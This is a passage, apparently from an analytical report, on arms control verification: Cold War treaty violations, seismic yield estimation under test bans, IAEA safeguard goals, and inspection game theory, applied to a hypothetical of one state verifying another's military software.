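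The INF inspections revealed smaller violations. Two SS-12 missiles were still at a base from which they should have been removed. Some SS-20s were briefly outside the boundaries of the sites where the Soviet Union was to destroy them. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials stopped American inspectors from X-raying missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory. Hafemeister attributes the violations mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and the two governments settled these matters by changing their practices. Such incidents would fit James Baker's phrase "patterns of marginal violations", but they revealed little about Soviet intentions.

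A more serious surprise came from outside the inspection system. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a shorter-range Soviet missile that the treaty also banned. The United States then learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria together held 72 of these missiles. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239, so it had left nearly a quarter of the total out of its declaration.

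Moscow said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, and none of the three countries was a party to it. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the rules on destroying associated warhead sections. But American negotiators hadn't asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles the United States shared with West Germany. Under the most demanding inspection system the two countries had yet accepted, inspectors could find a misplaced SS-12 at a declared base but still miss 72 missiles in places the system did not cover.

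### The biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It gives them no right to inspect one another. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its germ weapons work, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines.

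The most important early clue came from an accident. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The New York Times described a secret DIA report that attributed about 200 deaths to an explosion at a biological site and found "strong evidence" of illegal production or storage there. The American biologist Matthew Meselson later led a team that mapped where the victims had been and traced the outbreak to spores from a military laboratory, so the DIA had been right about the source. The team identified 66 deaths, which suggests the DIA's figure was too high.

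Reagan's findings of January 1984 stated that the Soviet Union "is violating" the convention, which was firmer wording than in their finding on a radar visible to satellites. American analysts may have been less united than this wording suggests. In a 1985 letter to Reagan, Helms complained of reports that the CIA was downgrading its assessment of the evidence for Soviet biological and chemical violations. The letter appears in the agency's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a file of briefing papers. The dispute was hard to resolve from outside because a laboratory growing anthrax for a vaccine can look much like one growing it for a weapon.

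Western governments learned the programme's scale only after people inside it talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts began visiting some of the programme's civilian sites in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia agreed to further visits, but the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s without giving the experts access to the military laboratories.

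Of the four cases, this one is the strongest evidence against the old standards. The programme was large enough to be militarily significant, and detection was not timely. The United States had good reason for suspicion by 1979 but did not learn the programme's scale for another decade. Public accusations did not stop the work.

Requiring American analysts to find smaller violations would not have corrected this, because they were struggling to measure a very large one. The stricter standard could have helped only at the start, if it had led the United States to refuse to join a convention without inspections. Even then the gain is doubtful, because Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union would have been free to build them without breaking a promise.

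### The 9M729 cruise missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres for as long as it remained in force. Its inspections, however, were to run for only 13 years after it took effect in June 1988, as CISSM's *A Russian View* (2019) explains. They had therefore ended before Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s.

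Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described the alleged deception in late 2018 in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed a country to test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put the missile on a ship or aircraft. He said Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either test could pass for a permitted one, so analysts had to establish that both involved the same missile. Coats thought Russia had probably expected other cruise missiles, developed at the same test site, to help conceal the violation.

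A could divide the testing of a secret procedure in a similar way. Its engineers might test one part in a defensive exercise and another in a harmless simulation, and combine them only in the command centre. B would then have to infer the forbidden procedure from parts that each had an innocent use.

According to SIPRI, the United States raised its concerns privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia denied any wrongdoing and asked for more information. Coats interpreted the request as an attempt to learn how the United States had discovered the missile. Releasing detailed evidence might persuade other countries, but it could also help Russia work out what to hide next time. Russia acknowledged the missile only after American officials published its designation in late 2017, and then maintained that its range was legal.

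Russia made accusations too, arguing that the launchers at American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland could also fire banned cruise missiles. Carnegie Endowment (2018) reports that the United States pointed to observable differences in the equipment, and that a meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission in December 2017 produced no breakthrough. A session in November 2016 had also failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The commission could not rule on who was right. UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that US-Soviet treaties created consultative bodies but no independent organisation to rule on disputes or enforce compliance.

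An article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show the missile to American specialists, who could examine features such as the size of its fuel tank while Russia concealed unrelated secrets. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not establish the missile's range. The displayed equipment might also have differed from the equipment in service, just as a disclosed procedure might differ from the one in use.

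By the end of 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, Russia followed, and the treaty ended that August. The United States had detected the violation before Russia deployed the missile, so in that sense detection was timely. But it didn't meet Nitze's fuller condition, because in the five or six years after its first complaint the United States found no response that denied Russia the benefit. Withdrawal left the Russian battalions in place and freed the United States to build comparable missiles. VCDNP's *Assessing the Prospects for Russia's INF 2.0 Proposal* reports that American forces have since taken missiles in this range to exercises in Denmark and the Philippines.

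How much the violation mattered militarily depends on what one compares it with. Coats said that the missiles threatened most of Europe and parts of Asia. He also said they would let Russia strike such targets without using up its long-range and sea-launched weapons, which implies that it could already reach many of them. The violation gave Russia more missiles that were cheap and hard to destroy.

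Stricter detection would have changed the outcome only if the risk of being caught could have deterred Russia. If Coats was right that Moscow expected its cover to work, inspections or a stronger American reputation for detecting such tests might have discouraged it. In his Arms Control Wonk article, Krepon suggests another explanation, which he labels speculative, that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover weapons it believed Gorbachev had given up for too little in return. A government with that motive might have gone ahead even if it expected to be caught.

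### The gap between finding and stopping

The dates show how little the speed of detection determined the speed of correction.

| Violation | When it began | When the United States found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1981 | July 1983 | The Soviet Union began dismantling it in 1990 |
| Undeclared SS-23s | Before the INF Treaty took effect in 1988 | Early 1990, from East Germany's announcement | German, Czech and Slovak authorities promised destruction; Bulgaria gave conflicting answers |
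| Biological weapons | By 1975, when the convention took effect | Strong suspicion from 1979; scale known from 1989 | Russia admitted the programme in 1992, but never opened its military laboratories |
| 9M729 missile | Tests began in the late 2000s | By 2013 | Russia deployed it, and the treaty ended in 2019 |

The United States knew about the radar and the cruise missile for years before it settled on a response that had any effect. It had more evidence about the radar when Gorbachev gave way than in 1983, but it had been almost certain from the start, so the added evidence mattered less than the Soviet Union's wish for a new agreement. In 2018, Russia does not seem to have wanted anything that the United States could withhold until Russia eliminated the 9M729.

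One argument for staying in a violated treaty is that violations are easier to expose, counter and reverse inside it than outside it, as a speaker defending the INF Treaty maintained at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. The Krasnoyarsk case supports this, since the ABM Treaty gave American officials an agreed rule to insist on for six years. The 9M729 case shows that a rule and a forum for complaints may still not be enough.

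Access mattered most where the forbidden activity left few signs detectable from a distance. The missed violations, involving the germ laboratories and the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, were in places where foreigners had no agreed access. The United States also had no right to inspect Krasnoyarsk in 1983 or the 9M729 test site, but it detected both violations because the radar was an enormous building in open country and the missile had to be flown to be tested. A secret change to A's software would leave even fewer signs than the missed violations did.

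### What the record leaves out

These cases became famous because something went wrong, or because powerful people thought it had. Compliance rarely gets as much attention. Hafemeister found that the INF section of the 1993 presidential report gave violations twenty times as much space as compliance, even though the acts of compliance included destroying 1,846 missiles.

Many smaller disputes were also settled privately. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reports that before Reagan took office the United States had raised many Soviet practices in a joint commission, and the Soviet Union had either explained them adequately or stopped them. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* quotes an American general who told the Senate in 1985 that the Soviets had complied with "the large majority of the treaties". An analyst who studied only the public accusations would underestimate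 both compliance and the usefulness of private complaints.

The opposite error comes from violations that nobody found. If $k$ is the number of violations detected and $d$ the detection probability, the expected true number is roughly

$$n = \frac{k}{d}$$

Five known violations would suggest a total of between five and six if the detection probability $d$ were 90%, but twenty if it were 25%. We can't tell from the record which probability is closer, because estimating $d$ requires knowing how many violations went undetected. The SS-23s and the germ programme prove that some violations escaped detection for a time. Both became fully known through political upheaval or a defector's decision, and a violation in a more stable state might have stayed secret.

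Deterred violations leave even less evidence. If a Soviet planner in 1988 proposed hiding 300 SS-20s and a superior refused because American inspectors might find them, verification worked, but there was no incident to count. The record would look the same if nobody had proposed it. Only internal government documents could distinguish the two cases, and the Soviet papers on Krasnoyarsk are unusual in showing what officials believed while they were denying the violation.

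Four cases are also too few to support any rate, and in all four the United States was judging Soviet or Russian compliance. The American accounts of the 9M729 still rest largely on secret intelligence, and Russia has never accepted them.

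## Attempts to put numbers on verification: nuclear tests and safeguards

Most officials who argued over adequate and effective verification avoided figures. Negotiators who wanted to limit nuclear tests needed them, because a treaty had to state how many inspections each side would accept or how large an explosion could be. The IAEA, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, also needs figures, because it has to tell its inspectors how many containers to open.

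### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were hard to verify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. When instrument readings did not show which had occurred, the United States wanted to send a team to inspect the site. The Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

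Both figures resulted from years of bargaining. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections and the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send spies. The IAEA recounts that in December 1962 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he might accept two or three. The United States lowered its number to seven in February 1963.

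In 1958 experts from eight countries, including both superpowers, agreed that a large enough network of instruments would identify at least 90% of seismic disturbances the size of a five-kiloton explosion, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. (A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Smaller explosions would be much harder to identify. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' estimate that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year, across all continental areas, would look just like a five-kiloton test.

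Suppose that the instruments pick up $n$ unexplained events in a year, that $k$ of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit $q$ events at random. If a visit always exposes a test, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-\binom{n-k}{q}\Big/\binom{n}{q}$$

| Unexplained events | Secret tests among them | Chance with three visits | Chance with seven visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
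| 20 | 5 | 60% | 92% |
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 14% | 31% |

Real inspectors would improve on these odds by going to the most suspicious events first. But a visit might find nothing, and SIPRI's *Technology and politics* argues that on-site inspection is much less useful than many in the West believed.

Seismologists could estimate $n$, but not how many tests a cheater would need before it gained anything, or how high a risk of exposure would deter it. Without those two figures, nobody could derive a quota of three, seven or any other number. The Soviet side did not even accept that the quota should depend on $n$. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko complains that Washington still tied the number of inspections to the number of unidentified events.

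Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, tried to use the geography of earthquakes to get round the impasse. His *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* points out that 38% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and 35% in Kamchatka, both remote places with few military secrets. Wiesner suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as a single nationwide quota of five.

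The arithmetic supports him. If 20 unexplained events were distributed like the earthquakes, two visits would cover 26% of those in the Kuriles and three would cover 24% of those elsewhere, while a single quota of five would cover 25% everywhere. Wiesner also proposed counting the quotas over five years, with yearly ceilings of four and three. The United States could then have made seven visits in one year, while the general quota still averaged Khrushchev's three. In August 1963 the governments settled for a narrower ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

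### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the Americans arrived at that figure. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, word came from Washington that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could easily monitor any of these limits, so the choice probably had more to do with the American weapons programme than with verification.

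To estimate a yield, an analyst first converts the size of the seismic wave into a magnitude:

$$m = \log_{10}\frac{A}{T} + C$$

Here $A$ is the height of the wave, $T$ is the time one cycle takes, and $C$ corrects for distance. The analyst then converts the magnitude into a yield $Y$, using a line fitted to explosions of known size:

$$m = a + b\log_{10}Y$$

The Americans had fitted their line to tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains why this line overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave. Under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the rock is cold and solid and transmits the wave strongly, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. American scientists had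 seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion they had set off in Alaska.

Analysts can remedy this by subtracting a bias correction from the Soviet magnitudes. If the correction is too small by $\delta$, they overestimate every yield by a factor of $10^{\delta/b}$. The true bias was probably about 0.35 magnitude units. If $b$ is set to 0.75 for illustration, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would appear to be about 440 kilotons with no correction and about 257 kilotons with half the correction.

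In 1977, according to Van der Vink and Paine, a scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary, but recommended about half the value the data suggested, which is roughly what the United States used. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, so it accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. The people who later read the yields as evidence of cheating did not always allow for this. Van der Vink and Paine blame the panel's decision for the repeated American accusations of "likely" Soviet violations from 1981 to 1990. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the accusations to a failure to account for geology.

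The other side also had a reasonable argument. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any bias correction "at best an educated guess". But tests in the same area share the same bias, so analysts can compare them accurately, and the paper found a pattern in these comparisons that suggested cheating. The largest explosions at the Kazakh site did grow markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. The comparison shows that yields rose, but not whether they rose from 75 kilotons to 150 or from 150 to 300. Some seismologists also suggested that the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic.

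### How a legal test can look illegal

Even with the right bias correction, readings scatter. American officials described the scatter as a "factor of 2", meaning that 95% of readings fall between half and twice the true yield. If the Soviet Union tested a bomb exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, half of the readings would be above it.

The verifier therefore has to set its alarm somewhat higher. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to a police officer who ignores a car doing 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and suggests that a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons would be needed before anyone concluded that a violation was likely. For a true yield $Y$, an alarm line $L$ and an uncertainty factor $F$, the chance of an alarm is approximately

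$$\Phi\left(\frac{2\ln(Y/L)}{\ln F}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the line at 190 kilotons:

| True yield | Chance of alarm, factor of 2 | Chance of alarm, factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kt (legal) | 25% | 4% |
| 200 kt | 56% | 65% |
| 225 kt | 69% | 90% |
| 300 kt | 91% | over 99% |

The top row shows the false alarm rate, and the other rows show detection probabilities. The more accurate instrument improves both, but neither reliably detects a test just over the limit.

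False alarms also become more likely as the number of tests grows. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if the Soviet Union set off 20 legal explosions of 150 kilotons, a system with factor-of-2 uncertainty would have a 92% chance of measuring at least one at 225 kilotons or more. About 10 of more than 200 actual Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit.

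Defense Department witnesses presented the error very differently, telling Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. This made it sound as if the Soviet Union could safely test at twice the limit. But a 300-kiloton explosion has only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less. The chance that two such tests would both measure that low is one in 1,600, and for three it is one in 64,000.

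Those last two figures assume the errors are independent. A bias shifts every reading from a site in the same direction, so a cheating state that knew the Americans were underestimating its tests could have exploited the mistake repeatedly. The half-sized correction, however, made Soviet tests look larger than they were.

The choice of confidence level could also make the same instrument seem better or worse. For a reading of 150 kilotons, a factor-of-2 error gives a range of 118 to 191 kilotons at 50% confidence. A factor of 1.5 gives almost the same range at 80%, and a factor of 1.3 at 95%. Seismologists use 95% by convention, but the Office of Technology Assessment warns that this may not be the right level for judging a treaty.

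### The 1988 joint experiment

The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered a factor of 2 good enough. They reasoned that one test over the limit would bring little military benefit and that a series of them would be detected. The Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for a new American device called CORRTEX. Many people suspected that it had chosen the standard to fit the device.

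CORRTEX required access to the test site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. The speed of the crushing indicated the yield. A one-metre error in the distance could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method was useless against a secret test, because nobody would have installed the cable.

Seismologists thought they could do as well from a distance by combining several kinds of wave. If $Z$ independent methods each have an uncertainty factor $K$, together they have a factor of

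$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. Averaging can't remove a bias, however. For that they needed a calibration shot, an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield they knew from some other measurement.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used seismic waves to estimate the Soviet explosion of 14 September at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They concluded that this supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had kept to the 150-kiloton limit. Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence, or about 1.6 at 95%, so the seismic estimate alone could not have ruled out a yield above the limit. Its agreement with the on-site measurements made the case for compliance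 much stronger.

The American explosion was more embarrassing. According to press reports cited by Van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismologists far away put it at 140. The American negotiator insisted the yield was clearly legal. He may well have been right, since an instrument accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could easily read 155 for a legal test, but the United States had accused the Soviet Union of violations based on readings with larger errors.

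The experiment largely settled the question of bias, though one explosion could not establish the error for every part of the Soviet site. It did not settle how accurate verification had to be. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violation and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, with new provisions for on-site measurement.

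### The IAEA's inspection goals

The IAEA has gone further than any arms control treaty in turning "enough" into figures that inspectors can use. Its equivalent of a militarily significant violation is the "significant quantity", the amount of nuclear material from which a state might make a bomb. In the IAEA glossary, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment for use in a bomb, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

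The agency also sets timeliness goals for detection. It has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, three months if it is in used reactor fuel, and a year if it needs further enrichment. These goals draw on the agency's estimates of how quickly a state could make bomb parts, such as one to three weeks from pure plutonium oxide and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. The estimates assume that the state has already built its workshops, rehearsed the process and finished the rest of the bomb.

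The third figure is the detection probability. Inspectors cannot measure everything, so planners choose the probability of finding a diversion and work out how many items to check. The traditional levels are 90% (high), 50% (medium) and 20% (low).

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kilograms has to empty four of them. If checking an empty can always reveals the theft, inspectors who choose at random need to check 87 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one, 32 cans for 50%, and 11 for 20%. Raising the chance of detection from medium (50%) to high (90%) therefore takes nearly three times as many checks.

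Critics have attacked the significant quantity because this calculation depends on it. The Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. If 4 kilograms were enough, the state would need to empty only two cans, and the inspectors' 87 checks would have a 68% chance of finding an emptied can instead of 90%. The agency's figure allows for material lost in manufacture and is not meant to be the physical minimum.

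In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, measurement error can be much larger than the amount the IAEA aims to detect. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms a year and could account for it only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA lists hiding a diversion within measurement uncertainty among the methods a state might use, along with replacing real fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another site during inspections. Its goals also cover a state that takes a little at a time until it has enough for a bomb, so they address the Heritage Foundation's objection about incremental violations more directly than Brown's test did.

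The timeliness goals are harder to defend under Brown's other test. With monthly inspections, a state that needs only 7 to 10 days to work plutonium metal into bomb parts could take the metal just after one inspection and finish well before the next. The inspections might still deter it, but they would not guarantee anyone time to respond.

Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, criticises the goals from the opposite direction. He grants that they are clear, but says they apply to hundreds of very low-risk facilities and that the agency lacks the resources to meet them everywhere. The agency has moved some way towards his position. The inspection criteria it developed between 1988 and 1995 assumed that any state might have the means to make a weapon, whatever else was known about it. Now the agency studies how each state could obtain bomb material and sets a target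 for each route, such as a required chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the agency may also accept longer detection times where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. This approach puts inspectors where they are most needed, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell what standard a particular state has to meet.

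### High, moderate and low confidence

American officials used a looser scale for SALT II. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982) cites Harold Brown's July 1979 testimony for five levels of confidence in the adequacy of verification: high, high-moderate, moderate, low and very low. Experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty they could not attain.

The scale is awkward because its words can refer to different things. "High confidence" might mean a 90% chance of detecting a violation, or 90% certainty that none has occurred. As Bayes' rule shows, the second depends on how much officials trusted the other side to begin with. The IAEA uses similar words but applies them to one quantity and gives each a number.

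Brown could be more exact about things that can be counted, such as missile tests. He testified that a new missile needed 20 to 30 test flights before its owner could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. If the United States had only a 10% chance of getting useful data from each flight, it would have an 88% chance of getting useful data from at least one flight in 20. That might justify "high confidence", provided that the Soviet Union did not encrypt the signals from every flight.

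It may be more honest to express some judgements in words than in numbers. Nobody had past cases from which to calculate the chance that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in a warehouse, so putting it at 73% would have suggested false precision.

### The decision behind the number

Once officials had committed to a number, seismologists could find the mistake in it. They could argue that the bias correction was too small, propose a better value and test it with an explosion. A finding of "moderate confidence" in Soviet compliance would have been much harder to challenge.

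Someone has to choose the standard against which a measurement is judged. An uncertainty of a factor of 2 covers 50 to 200 kilotons around a yield of 100 kilotons, but only 0.5 to 2 kilotons around a yield of 1 kiloton. The relative error is the same, but the hidden tests it might permit differ greatly in military value. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, deciding when uncertainty becomes unacceptable is a political judgement about whether a treaty's risks outweigh its benefits.

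Governments must also judge how to respond when a numerical goal is missed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017) points out that a missed IAEA inspection goal is not in itself evidence that a state has diverted anything. If the agency suspects a breach, or cannot verify that none has occurred, it reports to its members and the United Nations. According to an IAEA guide to safeguards, governments then decide what to do.

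State B could test its check of A's military software with something like a calibration shot. In an agreed trial, A would load altered versions on some machines and the disclosed procedure on others, without telling B's inspectors which were which. B could then measure its detection probability and false alarm rate for those alterations. It would learn much less about its ability to detect an alteration that A had kept out of the trial.

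## Game theory of inspection: how likely detection must be to prevent cheating

B could use a joint trial to estimate its detection probability and false alarm rate, but it would still have to decide whether they were good enough to deter A from cheating. Since the early 1960s, game theorists have approached that decision by comparing what a cheater stands to gain with what it stands to lose.

### The deterrence threshold

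Suppose that undetected cheating gains A an amount $G$, that timely detection costs it $L$, and that honest compliance brings it zero. If B detects cheating with probability $d$, A can expect cheating to bring

$$(1-d)G - dL$$

This is less than zero, so that cheating no longer pays, when

$$d > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) derives the same result for a state under an arms control treaty.

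If $G$ is 10 and $L$ is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%, so a fairly poor check is enough to deter cheating. If $G$ is 1,000 and $L$ is still 40, the threshold is 1,000/1,040, or about 96%. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters, so both can be measured in any unit a government cares about.

A hidden exception that let A destroy most of B's missiles in a surprise attack would put the threshold near 96%. B could not easily lower the threshold by threatening a heavier penalty, because a country that has just lost its missiles may be unable to impose one. B could instead try to reduce $G$ by dispersing its missiles so that an attack destroyed few of them. If $G$ fell from 1,000 to 100, the threshold would fall to 71%. Robert Gates relied partly on this kind of protection when he told the Senate that Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way under New START.

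The formula assumes that B detects cheating early enough to deny A the gain. If B finds out too late, A keeps $G$ but still suffers $L$, so A expects to lose by cheating only when $d$ exceeds $G/L$. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%. With a gain of 1,000 and the same loss, it would be 2,500%, so even certain detection would not deter A.

Avenhaus models a cheater whose gain grows steadily until an inspector finds the violation. If the only inspection comes at the end of the year and finds everything, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter cheating. Adding a mid-year visit that never misses a violation halves the necessary penalty. If the added visit catches only half of violations, the best time for it is a third of the way through the year, and the penalty must exceed two-thirds of a year's gain. Extra visits therefore help against a hidden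 arsenal that grows month by month, but do little against a software change that delivers its gain in the first hour.

### How much loss B can tolerate

The deterrence threshold depends entirely on A's gains and losses. B also has to consider the harm it would suffer if A cheated anyway. Let $c$ be the chance, in B's judgement, that A will cheat despite the check, $H$ the harm from an undetected violation, and $T$ the largest expected loss that B will accept. If timely detection spares B the harm, B needs

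$$c(1-d)H \le T, \quad\text{or}\quad d \ge 1-\frac{T}{cH}$$

Suppose a check has a 30% chance of detecting cheating, and A would gain 10 by cheating undetected but lose 40 if caught. The detection probability is above the 20% threshold, so A will comply if it reasons this way. But A's leaders may want the gain more than B supposes, or may be sure that nobody will catch them. If B puts the chance of cheating at 10%, and the harm from undetected cheating, $H$, is 1,000, B's expected loss is $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 1{,}000 = 70$. If B could tolerate a loss of only 20, it would need a detection probability of 80%.

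A check can also fail to deter A and still leave B with a tolerable risk. If A loses only 1 when caught and gains 10 when not, the deterrence threshold is 91%, so a check with a 50% detection probability will not stop A from cheating. But if an undetected violation harms B by only 20, B's expected loss is 10, which it can tolerate. Donald Rumsfeld's case for the Moscow Treaty was similar, since he thought the United States did not need to respond to what Russia did.

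Weissenberger combines the two problems by asking where B should set its alarm when it is unsure what kind of partner it has. If B knows that A will cheat unless deterred, the best setting is just strict enough to deter cheating, because a stricter one only produces more false alarms. But if B has slightly misjudged A's motives, that setting no longer deters A, and A switches from complying to cheating. Weissenberger therefore considers it natural to add some margin.

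B may do better without a check if it thinks A would probably comply anyway. Suppose a check wrongly accuses an honest A 20% of the time, and each false accusation harms B half as much as an unchallenged violation. In Weissenberger's model, checking is then worthwhile only if B thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A would cheat unless deterred.

### Why both sides randomise

Inspections cost money, and a treaty may limit their number. If B always inspects, A complies, and B is tempted to stop to save money. If B stops, A cheats, and B wants to start again. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, B inspects some of the time and A cheats some of the time.

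Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. The inspector should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, which makes paying and dodging equally attractive. Passengers dodge with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 euros and a cost of 1.50 euros per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, 2.5% of passengers would travel without a ticket, and the fines would exactly cover the cost of the checks.

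The frequency of checks in Munich roughly fitted the formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. The average inspection rate overstates the chance of catching a cheater who can anticipate inspections.

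*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors under a nuclear test ban. In the standard version, the potential cheater knows how many inspections there will be and sees each one as it happens. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) presents this version as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

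*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the smallest interesting case, which has two days and one inspection. A gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if B catches it, and B's payoffs are the reverse. If B inspects on the first day, A can cheat safely on the second, but if B waits, A knows that B will inspect on the second day. In equilibrium, B inspects on the first day with probability 1/3, and A cheats that day with the same probability. If A has not cheated by the second day, it does so only if B has used up the inspection. Out of nine cases on average, A cheats in five and B catches it in one.

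A fixed quota therefore lets A wait until the visits run out before cheating. Suppose B has three visits in twelve months, and each visit reveals only a violation committed that month. If A gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 40 if caught, von Stengel's formula shows that it can still expect to gain about 2.2. If B instead drew lots every month, with a one-in-four chance of a visit, it would still average three visits a year. But A would face a 25% chance of detection every month, above its 20% threshold, and would do better to comply. B would need permission to make many more than three visits in some years. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspection and use a public randomising device. The three annual visits that Khrushchev offered and the seven that Washington wanted would not have worked this way.

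Von Stengel also finds that B's best schedule does not depend on how many violations A intends. B can therefore follow it without knowing whether A has already cheated unobserved, as B would have to do with A's software. But he proves that this result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. A penalty that stays at 40 while the reward rises from 10 to 1,000 does not meet that condition.

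Better instruments would let B inspect less often. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, calls this a paradox of information. If a 20% chance of detection is just enough to deter A, B has to inspect half the time when an inspection finds 40% of violations, but only a quarter of the time when it finds 80%. A better instrument may therefore save B money without making A any less likely to cheat.

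### Announcing the schedule

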